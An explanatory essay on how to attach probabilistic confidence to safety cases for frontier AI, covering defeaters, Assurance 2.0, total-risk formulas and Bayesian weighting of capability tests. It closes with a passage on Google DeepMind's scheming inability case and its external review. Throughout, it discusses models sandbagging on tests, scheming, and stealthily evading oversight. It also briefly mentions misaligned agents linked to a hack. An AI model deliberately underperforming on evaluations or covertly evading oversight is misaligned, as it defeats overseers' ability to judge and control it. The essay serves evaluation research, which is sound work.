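# Probabilistic confidence in safety cases for frontier AI

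## What is a safety case, and why attach a confidence level to it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it for whoever must decide whether the system may operate, often a regulator. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of the practice to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Offshore engineering, aviation, railways and car manufacturing also use safety cases, and healthcare and high-rise building have adopted them more recently. They suit regulators who set a goal and require each company to show how its own design meets it, instead of prescribing the design. Engineers in these industries start the case early in development and revise it until the system goes out of service.

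Interest in safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) dates mostly from 2024. The British government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an ideal to work towards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

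Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but less of the practice behind it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and bird-strike tests are one step among many. Most AI safety cases start from a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing alarming. OpenAI's guidelines do cover training, but only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* also reported.

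### The cyber-misuse template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for one danger, that people will use a model to attack computer systems. It uses an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with every safeguard removed. The other kinds of argument are control arguments (the model could do harm, but safeguards stop it), trustworthiness arguments (it could do harm, but it reliably behaves well) and deference arguments (the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that it has reason to trust).

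In 2024, safety cases usually argued that a model was unable to cause serious harm. That is harder to argue for the strongest models of late 2026. The Indian Express links a July hack of the AI platform Hugging Face to misaligned AI agents, and OpenAI rebuilt its containment afterwards. The template still shows clearly how an inability argument is structured.

The top-level claim, which is the conclusion of the whole case, is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues did not define "unacceptable" with a number because they judged that nobody could yet reliably tie test results to a numerical limit on risk. Two subclaims serve as premises for the top-level claim. The first is that the system would not make attackers more capable at conventional cyberattacks, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any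 seen before.

The step from these two subclaims to the top claim also depends on a sideclaim, a stated condition under which the step holds (here, that conventional and novel attacks together make up all attacks). This one is true by definition, so the template leaves it as an assumption, but most sideclaims are harder to satisfy.

In a conventional safety case, the developer first writes down specific dangers, such as a person with no technical training using the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Because nobody can test this directly, the developer uses exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string of text in a target system, and checks whether the model's help lifts the untrained person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The results are evidence, meaning the observations and measurements that support the lowest claims. They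 bear on the real danger only if further sideclaims are true: the exercises resemble real attacks, the testers drew out everything the model can do, and the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

Such tests cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. Strictly, this part is no longer an inability argument, since monitoring and shutdown are safeguards. It also fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

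Feakins and colleagues criticise this part for another reason. The template attaches evidence straight to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between to explain why the evidence is enough. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had already filled in some of the missing steps. Their expansion includes a branch about speed of response, with details that they invented for illustration:

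| Part of the branch | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline |
| First subclaim | Incident monitoring picks up every novel attack within one day |
| Second subclaim | The developer revises the safety case in the light of the attack |
| Third subclaim | The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false |
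| Sideclaim | These activities follow one another with no delay between them |
| Evidence for the third subclaim | A successful test of the emergency shutdown protocol |
| Sideclaim for that evidence | The test was representative of real conditions |
| Defeater | Under pressure, the developer would not follow the protocol |

One day for detection and one for shutdown leave at most five for the revision. The subclaims alone do not guarantee the seven-day total, since a finished revision could go unread for several days. If the subclaims and the sideclaim are all true, the seven-day claim must be true. The total also depends on taking "becoming false" to mean that the revision has shown the top-level claim to be false, and a reviewer might well ask for that wording to change.

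Seven days matters because another branch of the argument puts a limit on the damage done in that time. Its premise is that no past novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and its conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack will not either. The branch depends heavily on that inference, which could fail if an AI-enabled attack spread faster than any on record. Barrett and colleagues do not present the expanded fragment as a strong argument, and they point out that it counts only financial harm.

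The last row of the table is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. It may be a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, to distrust the evidence, or to think that the claim doesn't follow even if the evidence is sound. The doubt about the shutdown protocol arises because developers have strong incentives against taking a product off the market, as Goemans and colleagues noted. A second defeater is that monitoring may miss attacks. Attackers try to hide and sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices, so Barrett and colleagues thought this doubt would quite likely survive investigation. A residual doubt is a defeater that remains and whose risk the developer knowingly accepts.

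### What a yes-or-no claim leaves out

Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that every claim in their template is binary, so it counts as wholly true once the evidence supports it. They expected developers in practice to believe such claims to varying degrees, but the tree of claims has no place to record this. Suppose one developer has rehearsed its emergency shutdown once, with a week's notice, and another rehearses every month without warning. Both could submit the same argument, and an executive or regulator would read the same claim at the top of each.

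*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a similar example from aircraft software. A strict testing standard requires engineers to show that each condition in a program's decisions independently affects the outcome. A looser one requires only that the tests take every branch of the program at least once. If assessors accept the looser tests as sufficient evidence, the argument can remain logically sound, but we would believe its conclusion less. Confidence is this degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and doubt is one minus confidence. A confidence of 0.95 in the seven-day claim leaves a doubt of 0.05.

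Barrett and colleagues propose several uses for such a number. A developer could use it to see which doubts matter most. If assessors gave 0.95 to the subclaim about shutdown and 0.7 to the one about monitoring, the developer should probably spend the next month working on monitoring. The developer could also use the number to choose between two arguments for the same claim, or to see how much confidence it would lose by replacing expensive evidence with cheaper evidence.

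Developers might also use the number to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work each level of risk requires, but frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves. A target level of confidence could help them do so, at least for systems of moderate risk. Barrett and colleagues expect it to help less for the most dangerous systems, because those call for the greatest possible effort anyway. Goemans and colleagues had in mind a wider discussion of how much confidence decisions on frontier AI should require compared with decisions in other safety-critical industries.

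Some of these uses need a more accurate number than others. An assessor can rank two arguments, or two weak points in one argument, as long as the assessor's errors affect both in much the same way. A rule for when to stop safety work needs a figure that is roughly right in itself. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the absolute values from their own calculations carry little significance, and they recommend using them only for comparison. Under that advice, developers can use the number to guide safety work but not to decide when it is done.

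### Assurance 2.0 and its order of work

Barrett and colleagues took their procedure from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby presented in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and have developed since. Bloomfield's early work, which included how to assess protection software for the reactor that became Sizewell B, contributed to the idea of a structured safety case. Assurance 2.0 starts with the logic of the case and considers probability last.

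The first task is to establish that the argument is sound, meaning that its steps are valid and its premises are true. Validity is largely a matter of structure. The claims must form a single tree, with one claim at the top and evidence or openly stated assumptions at the bottom. Software can check this structure, but people have to judge whether the premises are true. Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard for that judgment, which they call indefeasibility and which requires assessors to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

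Assessors separate what the developer measured, such as "the shutdown test succeeded", from the useful claim the measurement is supposed to support, such as "the developer will shut the model down within a day". If the evidence is weighty enough to pass a threshold, they treat the useful claim as true in the logical part of the assessment. This part doesn't distinguish strong evidence from barely sufficient evidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a probability later.

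The next step is to search deliberately for defeaters. A developer wants the safety case for its own product to succeed, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders join the search with the explicit aim of finding flaws. Reviewers can attach a defeater anywhere in the tree. Until someone answers it, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on that one count as unsupported. In the cyber example, an open doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown protocol removes support from the seven-day claim, the claim about novel attacks, and the top-level claim in turn. The developer can refute the defeater with an argument, change the system or the case so that the doubt no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, allow the last option only where the remaining risk is negligible.

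Only a case that has passed these stages receives a probability. The assessors put a number on each piece of evidence and each assumption at the bottom of the tree, then calculate upwards. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that earlier methods gave implausible results because they used one calculation both to grade an argument and to find out whether it was sound. In August 2025 they stopped recommending their own original rules for calculating confidence for general use, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) presents a new method.

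Others have since applied Assurance 2.0 to AI. Rushby lists an external review that a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, the British organisation where Barrett and colleagues also did their work, carried out on a Google DeepMind inability case. The review appeared as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), where scheming means that a model covertly pursues its own aims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does not assess confidence in its main example, the RobotCorp case, because that case is still too immature.

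By the same rule, the seven-day branch should not be given a number yet either, because both of its defeaters are open. Barrett and colleagues continued anyway to learn what the method would involve. To weigh the evidence on monitoring, they assumed that the remaining doubt was minor and concerned only how quickly the developer would detect an attack, even though the subclaim is that detection happens within a day.

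## What is the stated probability a probability of?

A safety case can involve both the probability that the system will cause harm and the probability that the argument about harm is right. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow. If forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, and that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. If the forecast were instead a 70% chance of sun, the 70% would be about the weather, and we would still want to know how far to trust the forecaster.

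The comparison with forecasting slightly overstates how well confidence in a safety case can be checked, because forecasters have a long run of old forecasts to check and frontier AI developers have almost no comparable record. Confidence is a degree of belief, so it is a subjective probability rather than a measured frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to reach it by rational methods, preferably by consensus. Assessors can also combine it with measurements, such as a run of tests without a failure.

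### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in our beliefs about the world, such as whether the evidence for a claim is conclusive.

A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but we can still give it a probability of failure because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when they will turn up. The same applies to a language model that would help with an attack only if a user happened on a particular way of asking. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some software experts once thought a program's probability of failure was meaningless because its failures are deterministic.

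Bishop and colleagues treat a system's probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when someone needs it) as a fixed but unknown number. This number describes the aleatory uncertainty, while an assessor's beliefs about its value describe the epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence can reduce without any change to the system.

For a single use, we can combine our uncertainty about whether a system is flawed with the randomness of its failures to get one probability. Over many uses, the difference between them matters a lot. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes it always fail, and otherwise never fails. It has a 99% chance of getting through 100 uses. A system that we know fails on a random 1% of uses has only a 37% chance, although the risk on the next use is 1% in both cases. For this reason, Bishop and colleagues warn against taking a cautious figure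 for one use and compounding it over a system's lifetime. Copies of an AI model share their flaws, so an error in the safety argument is likely to affect all of them at once.

### Internal, external and indirect assessment

In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim, and the argument has to support that number. For example, the RobotCorp case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* claims that harms arising without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The argument splits this limit equally between harm from mistakes and harm from scheming by an AI agent, allowing 1 in 40,000 for each. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so meeting both limits is enough to support the 1 in 20,000 claim, as long as harm without human malice can't arise in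 any other way.

In an external assessment, the probability is the assessor's degree of belief in the claim. For example, an assessor might be 95% confident that "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", a claim with no number in it. This confidence is easy to confuse with a probability inside the claim when the figures are similar. Being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults is different from claiming that it works 99.9% of the time, because a system with a critical fault may run for years before anything triggers the fault.

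In an indirect assessment, the developer shows that it followed a standard, and the standard supplies the probability. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) describes a similar practice in civil aviation, where thorough design and checking take the place of failure statistics for complex designs. But a standard can attach a failure probability to a level of work without guidance on how much to trust that probability. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues found this gap in IEC 61508, a standard for programmable electronic systems. Frontier AI developers can't use indirect assessment yet because they have no standard of their own.

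Bloomfield and Rushby recommend internal assessment when somebody needs an explicit figure for risk. They also think it plausible to combine the two approaches, with aleatory uncertainty inside the claim and epistemic uncertainty outside it. For example, a safety case could claim with 95% confidence that the annual risk of serious harm is at most 1 in 10,000. So far the RobotCorp case has only the number inside the claim.

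Relying on the inner number alone can be dangerous. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously worried that the O-ring seals might not hold up in the cold. Managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates, which Bloomfield and Rushby say understated the epistemic uncertainty.

### From confidence to total risk

Barrett and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as f(P_c, P_conf). Here P_c is the probability of safety according to the claim, P_conf is the confidence in the argument for it, and f is a function that they leave unspecified. The law of total probability, which adds up an event's probability over the separate cases in which it could happen, fills the gap:

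P(harm) = P(harm | argument right) × P(argument right) + P(harm | argument wrong) × P(argument wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula uses the probability of harm if the argument is wrong, which f does not include. Without that probability, we can't calculate the total risk from a claim and a confidence level.

A safety case might claim that the annual risk of harm is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence that the argument for this claim is right. The case where the argument is right contributes at most 0.95 × 0.0001, or 0.0095%, to the total risk. If a wrong argument means certain harm, the case where it is wrong adds 0.05 × 1, or 5%, so the total can be as high as about 5%, which is 500 times the claimed risk. If a wrong argument means a 1% risk of harm, that case adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, and the total is at most about 0.06%.

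Even in the milder case, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer makes the claim ten times stronger, 1 in 100,000, at the same 95% confidence, the total risk falls only from 0.06% to 0.051%. If the developer instead keeps the original claim and raises confidence in the argument to 99%, the total falls to 0.02%.

What counts as "wrong" depends on what the 95% measures, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If the 95% is confidence in the argument, the other 5% includes cases where the system is safe for reasons the argument doesn't give. If it is confidence in the claim, the other 5% contains only cases where the risk is above 1 in 10,000, and harm is more likely in those. In a single paragraph, Barrett and colleagues describe confidence first as belief in the top-level claim and then as the probability that the argument adequately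 supports it. The formula works with either meaning, as long as all its terms use the same one.

It also shows why 95% confidence in the cyber-misuse claim does not mean a 5% chance of a damaging attack. The 95% is confidence that the model's risk is acceptable, and an attack is possible but not certain whether or not that is true. To calculate the chance of an attack, we would need to know what level of risk counts as acceptable, and the template gives no number for that.

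### Where the reasoning comes from

Engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, during the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original requirement for the software in its main protection system was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The reactor also had a simpler protection system built in hardware, and a review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the hardware. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

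According to Bishop and colleagues, the reasoning at one stage seems to have been that people were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as simply true. Their 2011 paper works out when such a step is justified. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and is unwilling to say anything more. In the worst case that fits this belief, the failure probability is y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The average is

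y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

This is the total-probability formula, assuming that failure is certain if the expert's claim is wrong. To accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 based on a belief that the risk is 1 in 10,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in that belief. The doubt x and the claimed risk y have equal weight in the formula, so the total never drops below x, however small y becomes.

Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing and too conservative to be very useful in practice on its own. It becomes less conservative once the system has a record of working. An expert who starts with 99% confidence in a bound of 0.0005 must at first use a figure of about 0.0105, but this falls to about 0.0006 after 50 demands without a failure, assuming that the demands represent real use and that nobody has missed a failure.

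Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reached the same formula while studying a different subject, scientific reports that put a tiny probability on a global catastrophe. Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, and almost all of that comes from the possible flaw.

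The true flaw rate is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish three parts of an argument that can be wrong: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

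Small chances of error also add up in a long argument. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of a disaster at less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the analysis had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated annual risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

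Extra uncertainty can in general lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues point out that when an estimate is already close to zero, practically any alternative is higher. The AI figures are less extreme than those in physics, but still low enough for this to matter. Suppose that an error in the RobotCorp argument would mean a 1% risk of harm. A 0.5% chance of such an error would add 1 in 20,000 to the risk, as much as the total risk the claim allows. A 5% chance would add 1 in 2,000.

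### A strong claim or a weaker one

A developer can often choose between a strong claim that is hard to support and a weaker one that is easier to support. Barrett and colleagues contrast "Deployed system does not pose any cyber-risk" with a claim that the probability of harm above some number of dollars or lives is no more than some percentage. They expect the developer to have less confidence in the stronger claim. The developer can't use their unspecified function to choose between the two, but can use the total-probability formula after making an assumption about what happens if the claim is false.

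Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the risk from a system is at most 1 in 100,000, and 99% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. These beliefs are consistent, since the weaker claim is true whenever the stronger one is. The table shows the highest total risk that these beliefs allow.

| Claim used | If a false claim means certain harm | If a false claim means a 1% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
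| At most 1 in 100,000, with 90% confidence | 10% | 0.10% |
| At most 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| Both, with the weaker claim as a fallback | 1.0% | 0.02% |

The weaker claim is much better to rely on if being wrong could be disastrous, but the two claims give similar results if being wrong means only a 1% risk. Using both gives the best result. In the bottom row, there is a 90% chance that the strong claim holds and a 9% chance that only the weak one does, so the assumption about false claims applies only to the remaining 1%.

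Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, argues for such "backup claims" using airliners as an example. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, while the other 10% have one of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model with no other information accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer can show separately that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong, the passenger's risk drops to about 1 in 100,000. This additional evidence would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, add that even a modest backup claim improves the bound one can claim early in operation.

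As Ord and colleagues point out, the safety analysis for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had this structure. The first argument was that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge. They would have to lose it for the collider to pose a danger that natural cosmic rays don't. The third was that even if they did lose it, the long survival of dense stars under cosmic rays meant that black holes could not swallow the Earth quickly.

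For a frontier model, the main claim might be that it gives attackers no useful help, and the fallback might be that the developer would detect an attack and withdraw the model before the damage grew large. The fallback helps only to the extent that it still holds when the main claim fails. A second set of capability tests would be a poor fallback for the first if the model could deliberately underperform on both.

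### When nobody knows how bad an error would be

The obvious objection is that P(harm | argument wrong) is itself unknown, because it's hard to say what follows if an argument is wrong in a way that nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea of the value for the Large Hadron Collider. Bishop and colleagues (2024) imagine an assessor who decides that "1 is the only upper bound I can trust". With that value, even 99% confidence leaves a possible risk of 1%, whatever the claim.

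Ord and colleagues deal with this by working backwards. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of a flawed argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must then stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw were as low as 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument. We can do the same with the 1 in 10,000 risk claim held at 95% confidence. A decision-maker who would accept a total annual risk of 0.1% needs grounds for thinking that the risk is no more than about 1.8% if the argument is wrong, which is much easier to investigate than how bad the risk could be.

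Past experience could narrow the range further. In 2024 Bishop and colleagues proposed that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. They have the impression that carefully supported claims are usually not very dangerously wrong, though they cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as exceptions. Frontier AI's history is too short for such a study to settle much yet.

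Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, would rather not use a probability at all, because it does not show how much knowledge lies behind it. They show how one could calculate a claim's probability by a similar rule, using 0.5 to represent complete ignorance whenever the justification for a step fails, but they warn against doing so because the result would look more precise than the knowledge allows. They prefer to call a claim "uncertain" unless there is strong knowledge that it is true or false, and to reject any argument that still contains uncertain claims.

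The warning about 0.5 seems right, since ignorance about a claim is no reason to think it half likely. But a decision-maker who hears only "uncertain" cannot tell a possible risk of 0.06% from one of 5%. Giving the total for several values of the unknown term shows that difference without false precision. When the totals are this far apart, the developer would do well to first find out what would happen if the argument failed, and only then try to strengthen the original claim.

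## How strongly does a test result support a safety claim?

Most frontier AI safety cases ultimately rest on evidence from tests, and an inability argument requires the model to fail them. How much a failure should raise our confidence depends mainly on whether a model with the dangerous skill would also have failed.

### What a test measures and what the argument needs

A test result gives a measured claim, such as "the model failed nine of the eleven tests", but a safety argument needs a useful claim, such as "the model lacks this skill wherever we deploy it". *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends judging evidence by how well it supports the useful claim, because a result can strongly support the measured claim while hardly supporting the useful one.

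Evidence can greatly strengthen a claim and do nothing for another claim that follows from it. Suppose someone draws a card from a standard deck and tells us that it is an ace. The chance that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, yet the chance that the card is red stays at one half.

Sometimes a test result supports a different claim from the one that matters. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. Abraham Wald pointed out that these counts came only from planes that had survived. They showed that a plane could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still get home, while planes with heavy engine damage mostly had not. The engine therefore needed armour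 more than the fuselage did, despite having fewer holes in the returning planes.

Tests of AI models show only what a model did with the tools, instructions and number of attempts that the testers gave it, but a deployed model may have more of all three.

### From prior to posterior

The prior, written P(C), is the probability we give to a claim C before we see some evidence E. The posterior, P(C|E), is the probability we give it afterwards. To get from one to the other we need to know how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, P(E|C), and how likely it is if the claim is false, P(E|not C). Dividing P(E|C) by P(E|not C) gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then says:

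P(C|E) = P(E|C) × P(C) / [P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not C) × P(not C)]

Let C be the claim that the model lacks the skill, and let E be the result that it failed the tests. Suppose the prior P(C) is 70% and P(E|C) is 95%. P(E|C) is below 100% because a model without the skill may still pass by luck or through a loophole. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, the model solved eleven hard cybersecurity challenges but used an unintended shortcut on two of them. The company's experts counted both as solved because they thought the model could probably have managed without the shortcut.

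If the tests are strong, a model that has the skill will rarely fail them. With P(E|not C) at 5%, the likelihood ratio is 19 and the posterior is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.015), or about 98%. But a skilled model might also fail because the testers drew out its abilities poorly or because it was sandbagging. If these possibilities raise P(E|not C) to 50%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.9 and the posterior is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.150), or about 82%. The probability that the model has the skill is then about eight times higher for the same test score.

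P(E|not C), the probability of seeing the test result if the safety claim is false, is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Developers can check that the tests are possible to pass by giving them to skilled people, but this doesn't show how often a skilled model would fail, particularly one that had a reason to fail.

A result that looks favourable can even count against a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby retell an example by the statistician I. J. Good, in which we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Each world also has a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times more likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking one is evidence that not all ravens are black. Similarly, if a model fails a test that is much easier than its everyday work, the failure may be better evidence of sandbagging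 than of inability.

### Three measures of support

A high posterior does not show that the evidence was any good. An assessor who was 97% sure beforehand will still be 97% sure after a worthless test. Confirmation measures try to isolate what the evidence contributed. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including these three:

- Keynes's measure, from 1921, is the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior, log [P(C|E) / P(C)]. It captures the factor by which the evidence raised the probability of the claim.

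- Eells's measure, from 1982, is the posterior minus the prior, P(C|E) − P(C). It captures the rise in percentage points.

- Good's measure, which comes from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing during the war, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]. It captures how much better the evidence fits the claim than its opposite.

All three are zero if the evidence is irrelevant and negative if it counts against the claim.

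The table gives their values for the example above, using base-10 logarithms, and adds a case in which we were almost certain of the claim beforehand.

| Tests | Prior | Posterior | Keynes | Eells | Good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong: a skilled model fails 5% of the time | 70% | 98% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| Weak: a skilled model fails 50% of the time | 70% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
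| Strong, with a high prior | 99% | 99.95% | 0.004 | 0.009 | 1.28 |

The weak tests score higher than the strong tests with the high prior on Keynes's and Eells's measures, because a claim already at 99% has little room to rise. Good's measure gives the strong tests the same value in both rows, so it is the better guide to the quality of a test. Eells's measure shows more directly how much the test contributed to this particular argument. Keynes's and Eells's measures can also rank results differently. Raising a claim's probability from 1% to 10% scores higher on Keynes's measure than raising it from 50% to 90%, but much lower on Eells's.

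Such disagreements do not trouble Bloomfield and Rushby, who expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, and strong evidence is what safety assessors usually look for. They also see a benefit in having assessors answer different questions. To use Good's measure in its original form, an assessor has to think about what would happen if the claim were false. Keynes's measure has a variant that uses P(E|C) / P(E) and must give the same result as the original, so comparing the two can expose contradictions in an assessor's estimates. In the weak-test example, P(E) is 81.5% and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.815, or 1.17. An assessor who accepts those figures and the 70% prior but gives a posterior of 95% has implied a ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or 1.36, and needs to reconsider the estimates.

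Strong evidence does not by itself make a claim probable. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test for it never misses a case but gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, but the person's chance of having the disease is only about 9%. People asked this kind of question answer around 85% on average. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that people ignore how rare the disease is, while Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are reporting the strength of the evidence instead of the probability. An assessor of a safety case could easily do the same, so it is worth asking assessors separately for the strength of the evidence and the probability of the claim.

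### When a second test is worth running

Suppose we have evidence E1 and can collect a second piece, E2. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for what E2 would add, which Barrett and colleagues also use in discussing the cyber-misuse case:

P(C|E1 and E2) / P(C|E1) = P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|E1)

The left side is the factor by which E2 raises our confidence. The right side is largest when E2 is likely if the claim is true, but E1 alone gave us little reason to expect it. If a program has already passed many tests, we expect it to pass the next one, so another pass adds little confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines the program's code without running it.

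In our example, the weak tests left us 82% confident that the model lacks the skill. If we run more tests of the same kind, a model that hid its skill the first time will probably hide it again. If the chance of a second failure is 98% for a model that lacks the skill and 95% for one that has it, our confidence after that failure is still about 82%.

Suppose the developer instead trains a copy of the model briefly on similar tasks, which ought to bring out a hidden skill, and the copy still fails. If a model without the skill has a 90% chance of failing and a model with it has a 10% chance, our confidence in the claim rises to nearly 98%. Even this failure would not be very surprising overall, since we already thought the claim was probably true, but it raises our confidence because it would be surprising if the claim were false.

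### Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case based on this kind of evidence, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It is about scheming, and the developer applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-level claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument has two branches:

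- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled people.
- The model lacks at least one of these.

Situational awareness here means a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. The first branch relies on published research and on DeepMind's analysis of three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or people's decisions. The stealth argument is that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those employees to succeed.

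The second branch relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but loses points if an occasional check catches it. In one situational awareness test, the task requires a longer output than the model's settings allow, so the model can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes its own configuration. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven situational awareness challenges.

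### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, and Robin Bloomfield co-wrote the paper.

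Two members of the team weighed the test results by asking, for each claim, whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, the comparison behind Good's measure. They considered three dimensions: proxy validity (whether the tests capture the skill in question), performance (whether the model did badly on them) and transfer (whether the results show that the model lacks the skill in deployment). Their scale ran from strong, moderate and weak confirmation through neutral to disconfirmation.

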